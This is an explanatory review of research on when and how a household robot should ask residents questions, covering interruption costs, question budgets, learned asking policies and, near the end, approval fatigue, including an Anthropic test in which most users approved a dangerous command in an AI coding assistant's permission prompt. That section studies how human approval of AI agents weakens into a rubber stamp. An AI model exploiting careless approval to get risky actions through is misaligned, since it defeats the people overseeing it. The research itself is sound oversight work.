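*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot asked people where they were going. Each of the 30 participants, aged 18 to 22, memorised ten words and walked to one of four stations to write them down. The robot fetched the pen for that station. After a first round without the question, each person did 15 rounds with it.

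The robot asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away, either at the start or partway through. Three shapes identified each station. The robot could name all three and ask if that was the right station, ask whether the station had one particular shape, or ask "What station are you going to?"

Participants remembered 75.3% of the words in the round without a question. With questions, they remembered between 74.9% and 75.8% on average, whatever the distance, timing or wording. The only significant loss occurred at 5 metres, where 95.7% of the words they wrote down were correct, compared with 97.9% without a question. The researchers made 27 comparisons, so one result like this could easily be due to chance.

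Even so, people rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked, whatever the distance, timing or wording, though often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it clearly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres or asked the open question. The robot spoke at the same volume throughout, so people may have had trouble hearing it from 5 metres. Also, the round without a question always came first, when participants were fresh.

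People may also have rated the robot less helpful for asking because none of its 450 questions was needed. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and it fetched the right pen whatever the person answered. People might have rated asking higher if the robot had brought the wrong pen when it didn't ask.

For the carafe, these results suggest asking "Shall I take this to the kitchen?" rather than "Where should this go?", and asking from beside Ana's desk rather than from the next room. Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close by, even if it might not need the answer, to avoid asking from farther away later. That would make sense if the robot were passing Ana's desk anyway, but not if it had to go there each time. A yes-or-no question is easier to answer without thinking, which is a drawback if the robot needs her judgement.

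### When people prefer a question to silence

Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, invited 20 people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, to a laboratory that looked like a living room. Each acted out 12 everyday situations, such as coming home tired and wanting the light on. A hidden operator played the part of the smart home, switching on a light, fan, television or air conditioner, sometimes too early, too late or by mistake. The system either asked permission, announced what it had done or acted silently. Sometimes it also reported how confident it was that it had guessed correctly.

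Participants generally disliked it when the system acted without telling them, and some found this frightening. Whether they wanted a question or just a notification depended mostly on how likely the system was to be wrong. Most wanted it to ask when its confidence was low and go ahead when its confidence was high. They also wanted questions while it was still learning a habit. One participant wanted it to ask before turning on gas or anything else dangerous.

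Asking could be useful even when the system had guessed correctly. One person pointed out that if it told him before turning on the air conditioning, he could close the window. Similarly, a question about the carafe would let Ben move a chair out of the robot's path. An announcement would also do this if it came early enough, and nobody would have to reply.

People often tolerated wrong guesses if they made sense. One participant excused the system for choosing the wrong appliance because the two remote controls were next to each other. Another didn't mind the television coming on when he wanted the air conditioning, because he might have turned on the television next. A third didn't mind a wrong guess because he was already walking towards the switch. Participants were much less forgiving when the system was confident and wrong.

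Participants could correct these mistakes with one press of a button. People who forgive an unwanted fan won't necessarily forgive a broken carafe, so their tolerance is mainly a reason to let the robot try small, reversible things without asking. The participants were also acting out a few situations in a laboratory, so they didn't have to live with the system or answer the same question every evening.

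The study also showed how people might teach such a system. Some participants wanted to adjust its settings, and others would repeat a gesture until it learned. Some would move the remote controls farther apart to make their intentions clearer, and one kept staring at the light switch, hoping the system would notice. A household could end up rearranging its kitchen or changing its habits to suit the robot, without anyone counting this as a cost.

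Nine of the 11 people who mentioned how fast such a system should learn expected it to know their habits within a week. Some people preferred to give feedback later, all at once, instead of responding to several requests in a short time. A robot could save its less urgent questions for a quiet moment in the evening, but it would then have to leave the carafe on the table until Ana replied.

### Control over the robot

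Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would feel they had over four kinds of household robot. One acted by itself, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was run by a professional operator elsewhere, and one moved only under the user's remote control. Participants watched a video, read descriptions and answered six questions about each robot on a five-point scale.

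The researchers' statistical model predicts a score of 3.4 for the robot the user controls, 2.5 for the one the user taught, 1.5 for the autonomous robot, and 1.4 for the one with a professional operator. Autonomy by itself lowers the score by 0.87 points, and a third party's involvement lowers it by 2.00. The autonomous robot counts as having both because the manufacturer controls its program, but together they lower the score by about one point less than the sum of their separate effects. If a user trusts the third party, the score rises by 1.25.

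Teaching a robot could therefore be worth the effort for some people, because it lets them decide how the robot behaves without directing every movement. Sending help requests to remote staff, as 1X plans to do, would spare Ana some interruptions, but it could make her feel less in control of what happens in her kitchen. More than a third of participants raised concerns about security or trust when asked about having robots water plants and collect the mail.

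Participants also ranked the four robots for tasks with different risks. For the plants and mail, they preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding a dog, their most common first choice was to control the robot themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, they strongly preferred to control the robot themselves and ranked the autonomous robot last. They also wanted more involvement when a robot did a task than when a person did it.

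None of the four robots asked questions, so the study doesn't show whether a question would give people enough control. Someone who wants to guide the robot's hand while it prepares Mia's snack may not be satisfied with "May I use this bread?" The sample was also small, and 18 of the 21 participants were women. The participants didn't use a robot during the study, so they didn't experience how tedious it can be to control one through an entire chore.

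### A button instead of a question

In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of control. A robot took orders and brought items to groups of people in a mock restaurant. In one version, people could press a button on a tablet if something went wrong, which signaled only that the robot had failed. A language model then used the order and the robot's previous actions to work out what the mistake might be and plan a correction.

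The robot completed 21 of 38 tasks without the button (55%) and 43 of 50 with it (86%). However, only eight of those 43 successes came after someone pressed the button. The robot would presumably have completed the other 35 anyway, so its success rate in the second test would have been about 70% without the button. The two tests had different participants, and chance or other differences may explain the rest of the improvement, from 55% to about 70%.

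In each test, 36 people filled in a questionnaire. Their average rating for anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 3.1 out of 5 without the button and 2.2 with it, although more than 90% of users never pressed it. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having a way to correct the robot makes people less anxious. This is plausible, but the robot also made fewer mistakes in the second test, which could also have reduced anxiety.

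If they are right, a button could make a robot less of a burden to supervise without adding questions. Ana might worry less about the plates if she knew she could stop the robot at any time. But the button helps only if someone notices the mistake. Some people in the restaurant missed errors even though they were watching closely, and Ana would be in another room. Stopping the robot also doesn't help once a carafe has hit the floor. The robot should therefore still ask before an action that nobody can undo, and could rely on the button for mistakes that are easy to correct.

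### Are fewer questions always better?

Reducing the total burden on Ana, which includes questions, supervision, teaching, repairs and unfinished chores, is a better aim than reducing questions alone. A robot could avoid asking any questions by leaving every new object alone or by acting on every guess, but this wouldn't necessarily make Ana's life easier, because she would have to do the chores herself or clean up after the robot.

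If we compare robots only by how many questions they ask, one that never asks will always look better, even if it takes up more of a person's time. Suppose one robot asks Ana four questions a day, and each takes her 10 seconds to answer and 20 seconds to get back to what she was doing. That is two minutes a day. Another robot never asks, but Ana checks on it ten times a day for 10 seconds each time and spends four minutes correcting a mistake, which adds up to nearly six minutes. These figures are invented, and a few badly timed questions during client calls could reverse the result.

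The calculation for the mug and the carafe used a fixed interruption cost of half a point, but the cost varies with timing. If the other figures stay the same, asking about the carafe is worthwhile as long as the interruption cost is below about 1.55 points. If the cost is 2 points because Ana is on a call, the robot should leave the carafe alone and ask when she has finished. For the mug, the limit is only 0.13 points. Good timing reduced annoyance by 56% in Adamczyk and Bailey's study, but even if it reduced the whole interruption cost by that much, the cost would still be 0.22 points, so the robot should not ask about the mug at all.

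The calculation also leaves out any value Ana places on having a say. She may want the robot to ask before it gives Mia anything to eat, even if it always chooses correctly. If a success is worth 2 points and there is a 5% chance that she wrongly refuses, asking loses an average of 0.1 points through wrong refusals. Asking is still better than acting, even at zero risk, if having a say is worth more than 0.1 points more to her than avoiding the interruption. Ana would then welcome the question even though it would count as unneeded.

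That isn't a reason to ask about everything, because people may like a question the first time and resent or ignore it by the twentieth. None of these experiments followed a household for weeks and counted how many questions the robot asked and how many the residents refused to answer. Banerjee and colleagues counted ignored requests, but only in sessions of about 50 minutes, and a manufacturer can't tell from a single session how many questions a family will accept each day. Patel and Chernova used simulated residents partly because long studies with real people are costly and risky, and they say researchers still need to study how people adapt to robots over time.

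### Different residents, different costs

The experiments on computer tasks are most relevant to Ana's work. She isn't always available when she's at home, so she could share her calendar with the robot or set hours when it may ask only about urgent risks. Ben might prefer questions in the evening, when Ana wants to be left alone. Even with the same instructions, the two people who chose when the robot would interrupt in Banerjee and colleagues' study made different choices. One never interrupted a building task, while the other sometimes sent the robot in just before a task was finished.

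Parents may want more questions when a child is present. One participant in the smart-home study wanted the system to ask before turning on the television because it could distract children from reading. The snack for a child with allergies was also among the tasks people most wanted to control themselves. But a spoken question can disturb everyone in the room. Another participant preferred a voice assistant when alone and a watch or phone when others were nearby. If Mia is doing homework beside Ana, a message on Ana's watch would interrupt Ana but not Mia.

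Mia herself may have trouble correcting the robot. Terashima and colleagues found that primary school children were especially likely not to press the button when the robot failed. The children also found the robot's next action harder to predict than adults did, rating its predictability 3.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1. If Mia doesn't complain, the robot shouldn't assume that everything is fine.

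There is much less evidence about older people like Rosa. The participants were 18 to 40 in Bailey and Konstan's experiment and no older than 34 in the studies by Mannem, Banerjee, Chiang and Yang and their colleagues. If Rosa has trouble hearing the robot or getting up to see what it means, each question will be more of a burden to her than it was to those participants. But she may also care more about deciding what happens to her belongings. Yang and colleagues cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health and wellbeing in older adults, although that research doesn't show that questions from a robot would have this effect.

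Disabled residents may face the same conflict more often, because they could depend on the robot for many more tasks. Someone who finds speaking tiring may want fewer spoken questions but still want to control how the robot feeds or moves them. Yang and colleagues note that people using robots for feeding or navigation wanted control at different points in the robot's movement, and call for more work with physically disabled people. Terashima and colleagues suggest trying gestures and gaze instead of a button. For a resident who can't easily speak or press a button, a robot that detects a glance towards "yes" or "no" could make answering less tiring, as long as it doesn't mistake an ordinary look around the room for permission.

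## When and how often should the robot ask?

Suppose the robot asks Ana about the carafe at 10:00 and she says yes. At 10:05 it finds a glass bowl it has never handled. Whether it should ask again so soon depends on how its rule for asking factors in the 10:00 question.

| Rule | What the robot does about the bowl at 10:05 |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Asks if the risk is above the threshold, just as it would have at 10:00 |
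| Daily budget | Asks if it has any questions left, and then has one fewer for the afternoon |
| Cost that falls after each question | Asks only if it is much more uncertain than it would need to be an hour later |
| Learned model of workload | Asks if the likely gain outweighs the burden it predicts from earlier questions |
| Learned policy for useful help | Asks if it would probably fail alone and help has worked in similar situations |

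### Thresholds and budgets

With a fixed threshold for asking, the robot's questions come in bursts because new objects arrive in bursts. When Rosa moved in with thirty boxes, a threshold that had worked well for months could have produced dozens of questions in one morning. Calibrating the threshold makes the robot's success rate more predictable, but it doesn't spread the questions out.

A daily budget limits how many questions the robot can ask. In *PACT*, each question uses one unit of the budget, and when none are left the robot acts on its best guess. That is tolerable in a simulation where a wrong guess only leads to unhelpful assistance. With the earlier figures for the carafe, acting without asking is worth −0.60 and leaving it alone is worth 0, so a household robot that has used up its budget should leave new glassware where it is.

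*PACT* also proposes a score for comparing such robots, which divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A simulated day has 12 steps, one per hour. Suppose a robot that never asks gets 60% of them right, for a score of 0.60. If it asked six questions and got 85% right, its score would drop to 0.85 / 1.5, or 0.57. Which robot Ana would prefer depends on what the mistakes were, but the score treats all mistakes alike. It also penalizes every question equally, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

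A budget shouldn't apply to every question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies software agents with interruption budgets. Its instructions for a shopping agent limit optional questions but not required ones. A request that combines the two counts as optional, so the agent can't avoid the limit by attaching a minor question to a necessary one. A reviewing step also blocks questions that the agent could answer with its own tools. Under similar rules, the robot could always ask Rosa before throwing out her letters, but asking which shelf the glasses go on would count against its budget.

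### A cost that falls after each question

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, make a question expensive just after the last one and then gradually cheaper. Their robot helps someone cook without knowing which dish they have in mind. If t is the time since the last question, the cost of asking is

C = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × t / T

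until time T, and C_min from then on. The robot asks when

H > C × ln n,

where H is the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal and n is the number of goals it considers plausible. The largest possible entropy for n goals is ln n, so the rule compares the cost with the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. The same costs therefore work for three goals or thirty.

Suppose C_max is 0.9, C_min is 0.3 and T is 30 minutes. The robot is considering three places for the glass bowl and gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so the entropy H is 0.80. Five minutes after the last question, C is 0.8 and the threshold for asking is 0.88, so the robot doesn't ask. After ten minutes, C is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.77, so it asks. If it had no idea which of the three places was right, H would be 1.10 and it would ask at once. After half an hour, it would ask even if it were 90% sure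 of one place and gave the others 5% each.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions averaging about 23 steps, the robot asked 1.9 questions per session. With a small language model, asking raised the share of steps in which the robot had identified the right dish from 57.5% to 75.2%, and cut its unhelpful actions from 4.9 to 4.1 per session. The comparison was with a robot that never asked, so it doesn't show whether the falling penalty for asking worked better than a fixed one. The simulated cooks couldn't get annoyed by questions, and Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with real people, all from their own research group.

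This rule depends on how unsure the robot is about what someone wants, but not on what could break. A designer can fix that by using the falling cost of asking as c in the earlier calculation. Suppose c is 3 points just after a question and falls steadily to 0.5 over an hour. Asking about new glassware is worthwhile when c is below about 1.55, so the robot would leave the bowl alone for 35 minutes after its last question and then ask. The limit for a mug is 0.13, which c never reaches, so the robot would never ask about one.

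### LinUCB-QG: predicting the burden of a question

If the burden of a question is assumed to depend only on time, it is the same for an easy question and a hard one. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) predict the burden from the kind of question, what the robot has already asked and what else the person is doing. Their method, LinUCB-QG, controls a robot arm that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. The arm can spear a piece of food in six ways, and it can choose one itself or ask the person which to use.

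For each way, the robot estimates the chance of success and adds a margin of uncertainty that shrinks with experience. It then calculates the worst-case gap between the two options that look best:

G = (second-best estimate + its margin) − (best estimate − its margin).

If G is larger than w times the predicted workload, the robot asks. The weight w sets how much workload counts. Suppose the robot estimates that a tilted fork has a 60% chance of picking up a slice of banana and a vertical fork has a 50% chance, both with a margin of 30 points. In the worst case, the tilted fork succeeds 30% of the time and the vertical one 80%, so G, the difference, is 0.5. With a predicted workload of 0.4 and w set to 1, the robot asks. Once it has handled enough bananas for both margins to shrink to 10 points, G is 0.1 and the robot chooses for itself.

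G measures how likely the robot is to choose the wrong option, but not whether any option is good. If the robot were certain that one grip on the carafe would fail 95% of the time and the other 96%, G would be below zero and the robot wouldn't ask. A household robot would need a separate check on the risk of the best option.

To train the workload model, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants added numbers, transcribed a video or did nothing else while a "robot" asked them a question every minute or two. Some questions were multiple choice, some required drawing a box around a piece of food, and some were open-ended, such as why the robot had failed to pick up a melon. After each question, participants rated how demanding it was, how rushed they felt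 and how hard they had worked.

On a scale from 0 to 1, workload averaged 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant but small, and part of it may come from the wording of the question, since the first group rated mental or physical demand while people without limitations rated only mental demand. The resulting model predicts individual ratings only roughly. For people without limitations, its typical error was about 0.24, compared with 0.31 for always predicting the average starting workload.

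The researchers then simulated the robot with workload models trained on different groups. Success here is the average chance that an attempt to pick up a piece of banana or carrot works.

| Robot | Food items it asked about | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0.29 |
| LinUCB-QG, model from people with limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |
| LinUCB-QG, model from both groups | 67% | 0.50 |
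| LinUCB-QG, model from people without limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
| Always asks | 100% | 0.73 |

When the robot used the model of people with limitations, it asked them few questions but did hardly better than a robot that never asked. A difference of 0.04 in the ratings seems too small to justify asking so little. The two models differed much more in simulation. Both started at a workload of 0.5, but when the robot asked about every item, the model of people without limitations predicted a fall to 0.23 and the model of people with limitations predicted a rise to 1.0. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their models' predictions over time are not always intuitive. A designer who relied on such a model could give disabled people worse help to protect them from a burden they hadn't reported.

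The researchers also tested a real arm with 18 people without limitations and one person with multiple sclerosis. Each plate held banana, carrot and melon, and the robot had up to three attempts at each.

| | Never asks | LinUCB-QG | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per plate | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Items picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Change in workload | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

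LinUCB-QG picked up 26% more food than the robot that never asked, and it increased workload by 47% less than the robot that always asked. It mostly asked about the banana, which was the hardest item. By asking 1.74 questions per plate, it picked up about half an item more than the robot that never asked. The robot that always asked needed another 1.26 questions to pick up only 0.15 items more.

The participants had nothing else to do during this test, so Ana might find the same questions more of a burden. The person with multiple sclerosis rated the workload low whichever robot they used. The researchers suggest this was because the questions were easy and this person was used to asking others for help every day. Someone in that position should be able to set w themselves, instead of having the robot infer it from their diagnosis.

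### Asking only when help will do good

LinUCB-QG assumes that the person knows the right answer. Jiang and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, instead trained their robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much with help. It learned from 134 simulated missions in which it had sometimes got stuck. During training it gained reward when a request led to progress, and lost reward when it asked, got no reply and made progress anyway. In use, it mostly asked when it was unlikely to make progress alone, and especially when help seemed likely to work.

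Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent one whenever it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, the learned policy decided when to send alerts. In all three sessions, participants also had to check photos of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

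| | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy sent 37% fewer alerts than the threshold rule and lowered the workload score by about four points. Workload was highest in the session without alerts, because people had to keep watching the robot to see whether it was stuck. Several people said that alerts were most useful while they were checking photos. Participants' trust in the robot and how useful they found the alerts didn't differ significantly between the rules.

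The benefit of alerts may not carry over to a home. These participants were responsible for the robot's progress, so they had more to monitor when it was silent. Ana isn't watching the robot while she works. If it never asked her anything, it could add almost nothing to her workload until it broke the carafe. Even the learned policy sent about one alert a minute, which suits a supervisor but would be far too often at home.

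A household also has no measure like explored area, which the robot could use to tell within seconds whether help had worked. If a designer counted an answer as useful only when it changed what the robot did, and Rosa said yes to the first ten questions about her belongings, the robot would learn that asking her made no difference and stop asking. A rule should therefore require the robot to ask for permission, though it can learn from experience when to ask for help.

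### Grouping questions and waiting for a break

If the robot groups its questions, people have to get back to their work only once. In the earlier example, four separate questions took Ana two minutes a day, mostly spent getting back to work. Asking all four during one interruption would take one minute. The robot should still wait for an answer to each question before asking the next, because a single "yes" to a list may refer only to the last item. Ana is also more likely to approve everything on a long list without thinking.

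Grouping questions has a drawback when the answer depends on seeing the object. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. The robot needed to learn things like who owned a mug and where it belonged. In one condition it asked during the tidying, in another it asked afterwards, and in a third people decided what to teach it.

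Eleven of the 18 participants gave their top ranking to questions asked during the task. They said they had to recall less of the situation than when the robot asked afterwards, because the object was in front of them. Others preferred to finish first, and some said the questions interrupted what they were doing. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Hu and colleagues studied people who were already handling the objects, so the result applies more to Ben unloading the dishwasher than to Ana at her desk. The robot could ask Ben where a new jug goes while he is holding it, and wait until the evening to ask general questions, such as whether it may use the dishwasher after ten at night.

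The experiments on interruptions suggest waiting until someone finishes a step, but the robot also needs a deadline in case no break comes. If Ana has meetings until 13:00 and the robot needs an answer by 12:00 about whether to wash the tablecloth for guests, it could message her at 11:00 and leave the cloth alone if she doesn't reply. A question with no deadline can wait until the evening.

### Choosing how to ask

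How the robot asks determines how much a question disturbs people and how soon they notice it. A spoken question gets attention at once, but everyone in the room hears it. A message on Ana's phone can wait until she looks, so it suits questions that aren't urgent. If something could injure someone in the next minute, the robot should speak, even if Ana is on a call.

A photo can also improve the answer. Ana can't tell from her desk whether the carafe is full or how close it is to the edge, and a photo would show her both. The robot should still tell her what the photo can't show, for example that it has never lifted this carafe.

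Another advantage of a written question is that the robot can withdraw it, which it can't do once it has asked aloud. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent can search for missing information, ask for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. After asking, it can keep searching and cancel the question if it finds the answer first. A household robot that has sent a message asking where the carafe goes could open the sideboard, see an empty space among the other carafes and delete the message.

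Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. In the model, if the information exists with probability p and each search finds it with probability α when it does, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. The robot might therefore look in two cupboards and then ask, instead of searching the whole kitchen.

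In the model, the robot also has a reason to ask earlier when it has other work to do. Suppose Ana has a 20% chance each minute of seeing a message and answering it. If the robot asks about the carafe with ten minutes of plates left to clear, the chance that she answers before it finishes is 89%. If it asks with two minutes left, the chance is 36%, so it will probably have to wait or come back later.

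In tests on 864 artificial cases, a method that accounted for how tasks delay one another cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that the designer knows how often the person is available. A manufacturer would have to estimate availability separately for Ana, Ben and Rosa.

### When nobody answers

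The right default when nobody answers depends on how far the robot has got. If it hasn't touched the carafe, it can do another task and leave the question open. The robot in the earlier study of interruptions gave up after two minutes, but a written question can stay open for hours. Before acting on a late answer, the robot should check that nothing important has changed. When Ana says yes at 10:40, she may be thinking of an empty carafe that Ben has since filled with hot tea.

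If the robot has picked up the carafe, it should put it back where it was, provided the place is still free and the grip is secure. If the carafe is slipping, the robot should set it on the nearest stable surface, even if that is the carpet. Stopping in place is safe for a robot on the ground that has lost its way, but not for an arm holding a full carafe over Mia's head. The designer therefore has to choose a safe stopping position for each action before the robot starts it, and if there isn't one, the robot should ask first.

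A robot can still be useful while it waits for an answer. *Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that never asks anything. It works alongside a person or between their steps, for example by bringing a knife to the counter before they need it, and it can also choose to do nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested it mostly in simulation, on people who followed a fixed script, so it didn't have to handle anyone changing their mind. Ana's robot could similarly have a list of familiar chores that need no one's attention, such as emptying the laundry basket, to do while it waits.

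### One day in Ana's household

These parts could fit together as follows. The robot never lights the hob. It always asks before an action that could injure someone or dispose of another person's belongings, and it treats silence as a no. It may also interrupt the household up to four times a day with optional questions. An optional question costs 3 points just after the previous one, and this falls to 0.5 over an hour, but the cost is 5 whenever Ana's calendar or voice shows she is on a call. All new glassware has the same risks and benefits as the carafe, so asking about it is worthwhile when the cost is below 1.55.

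| Time | Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 07:50 | There is a new mug on the breakfast table. | Carries it without asking, because a question would gain too little. |
| 08:20 | The carafe is full, and Ana is waiting for the kettle. | Asks her in person at a cost of 0.5. She says yes. |
| 08:40 | It finds a new glass bowl. | Leaves it and clears the plates, because the cost is still 2.17. |
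| 09:00 | The cost would now be 1.33, but Ana has joined a client call. | Keeps waiting, because the call raises the cost to 5. |
| 10:30 | Ana gets up for coffee. | Asks about the bowl and then about a glass cake stand, in one interruption. |
| 13:00 | Ben tells it to throw out the post in the hall, which includes letters to Rosa. | Messages Rosa. She doesn't reply, so it leaves her letters and does the laundry. |
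| 15:45 | Mia has put a pot of hot tea near the edge of the table, and Ana is on a call. | Tells Mia to stand back and calls Ana at once, without using up the budget. |
| 17:30 | A vase that Ana said it could move starts to slip, and nobody answers its call for help. | Lowers the vase onto the rug and sends Ana a photo. |
| 20:00 | The family has finished dinner. | Asks where the cake stand belongs and whether it may run the dishwasher at night, and asks Rosa about her letters. |

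The robot uses three of its four optional interruptions. A robot that asked whenever the risk was above 1% would also have interrupted breakfast to ask about the mug, and asked about the bowl at 08:40, only 20 minutes after the carafe.

The researchers tested these parts separately, mostly in simulations or short sessions. The costs in this example are invented, and Ana would need to correct them as she went along. If a client phoned unexpectedly and the robot came in before it heard her talking, she could hold up a hand. The robot could then count the interruption as a question it had already asked, raise the cost to 3 again and go back to the plates.

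## When does approval become a rubber stamp?

Approval becomes a rubber stamp when someone says yes without examining the request. Ana may pay much less attention to the robot's last question of the evening than she did to its question about the carafe at breakfast. An unexamined yes sounds the same as a considered one, so the robot goes ahead. Any safeguard that assumes careful answers, such as KnowNo's guarantee, then gets weaker without anyone noticing.

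Software developers often call this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for what happens when people approve many requests and stop paying close attention to what they're approving. But people also answer carelessly for other reasons, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

### Four reasons for a careless yes

Suppose the robot has loaded the dishwasher and asks, "May I start it?" Rosa's wooden salad bowl is inside, and the hot water will crack it. Ana says yes from her desk.

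She may have heard the question so often that she no longer takes it in (habituation). She may assume the robot has checked the load and so not check it herself (automation bias). She may not know that the wooden bowl is in the load, or that hot water cracks wood. Or she may just want the robot to go away so she can finish an email.

| Cause of the yes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
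| Habituation | Ana catches fewer errors as questions accumulate, and more after a break or when the question looks or sounds different. |
| Trust in the robot's judgement | She approves more readily when the robot sounds confident, and checks more carefully after she has seen it make a mistake. |
| Lack of knowledge | She can't say what would happen, even when she is rested and listening. Better information improves her answers. |
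| Wish to be rid of the question | She gives whichever answer ends the questions soonest, and refuses more often if refusing takes less effort. |

A high approval rate doesn't show that approval has become a rubber stamp. If 97 of the robot's 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve all 97. To measure carelessness, researchers need requests that they know should be refused.

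### What repetition does to attention

The best evidence of habituation comes from security warnings on computers and phones. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track people's brain activity as they viewed repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

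Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for five days with fMRI and eye tracking. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Their eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

In a second experiment, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked to delete their photos, charge their credit card, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day, about as many as the robot's four optional questions. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only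 55%.

Habituation fits this decline better than lack of knowledge does. Rejections rose after a day's rest and fell more slowly when the warnings kept changing their appearance. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky, and at the end they still rated those permissions as very worrying. But they may also have wanted to finish sooner, since they needed three apps a day and each refusal meant finding another one.

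Habituation can also spread from one signal to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who are used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. If this happens with robots, announcements that the laundry is done could make Ana pay less attention to a question about the gas. A budget that counts only questions would not account for this effect.

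### Questions that people can't judge

Someone can also read a request carefully and still not know whether to approve it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screens that Android showed people before they installed an app, which listed what the app would be able to do. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed.

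Making these screens more noticeable would have drawn more attention to them without helping people understand them. Still, 20% of the laboratory participants knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well, and 20% could describe a time when a permission had made them cancel an installation.

A household robot's questions use more familiar words than a phone permission like "read phone state", but they can be just as hard to answer well, for example when Ana has to judge the robot's grip from another room.

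### Why ignored alarms aren't always careless

Hospital alarms are far more frequent than a robot's questions would be at home. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80% of which require no action from staff. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing an alarm without checking it if the same one had been sounding for days.

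*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The first was that clinicians had too much to sort through, so those who received more alerts per visit should accept fewer of them. The second was that clinicians became desensitised over time, so acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline.

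The records supported the first explanation. For each additional reminder about recommended care they received per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't show the expected decline over time. The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that how many questions a robot asks at once can matter more than how long someone has lived with it.

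Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts about prescriptions. Depending on the study, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. A common reason was that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. If Ana approves the same safe action every day, she may have a similarly good reason.

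Acceptance of alerts doesn't always decline over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about painkillers that are riskier for some patients because of their genes. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. There were only 2,361 alerts in those five years, and each concerned a specific fact about the patient.

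### What people approve when software agents ask

The closest published parallel to a robot's questions is the permission prompts of programs that carry out tasks on a computer and ask before risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of these prompts in the company's programming assistant. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned a test in which the right answer was to refuse. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not have run even if they approved it.

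Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like habituation, but even testers who had seen few prompts approved the command about 83% of the time. They may have trusted the assistant, failed to understand the command or wanted to finish the job, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the experiment.

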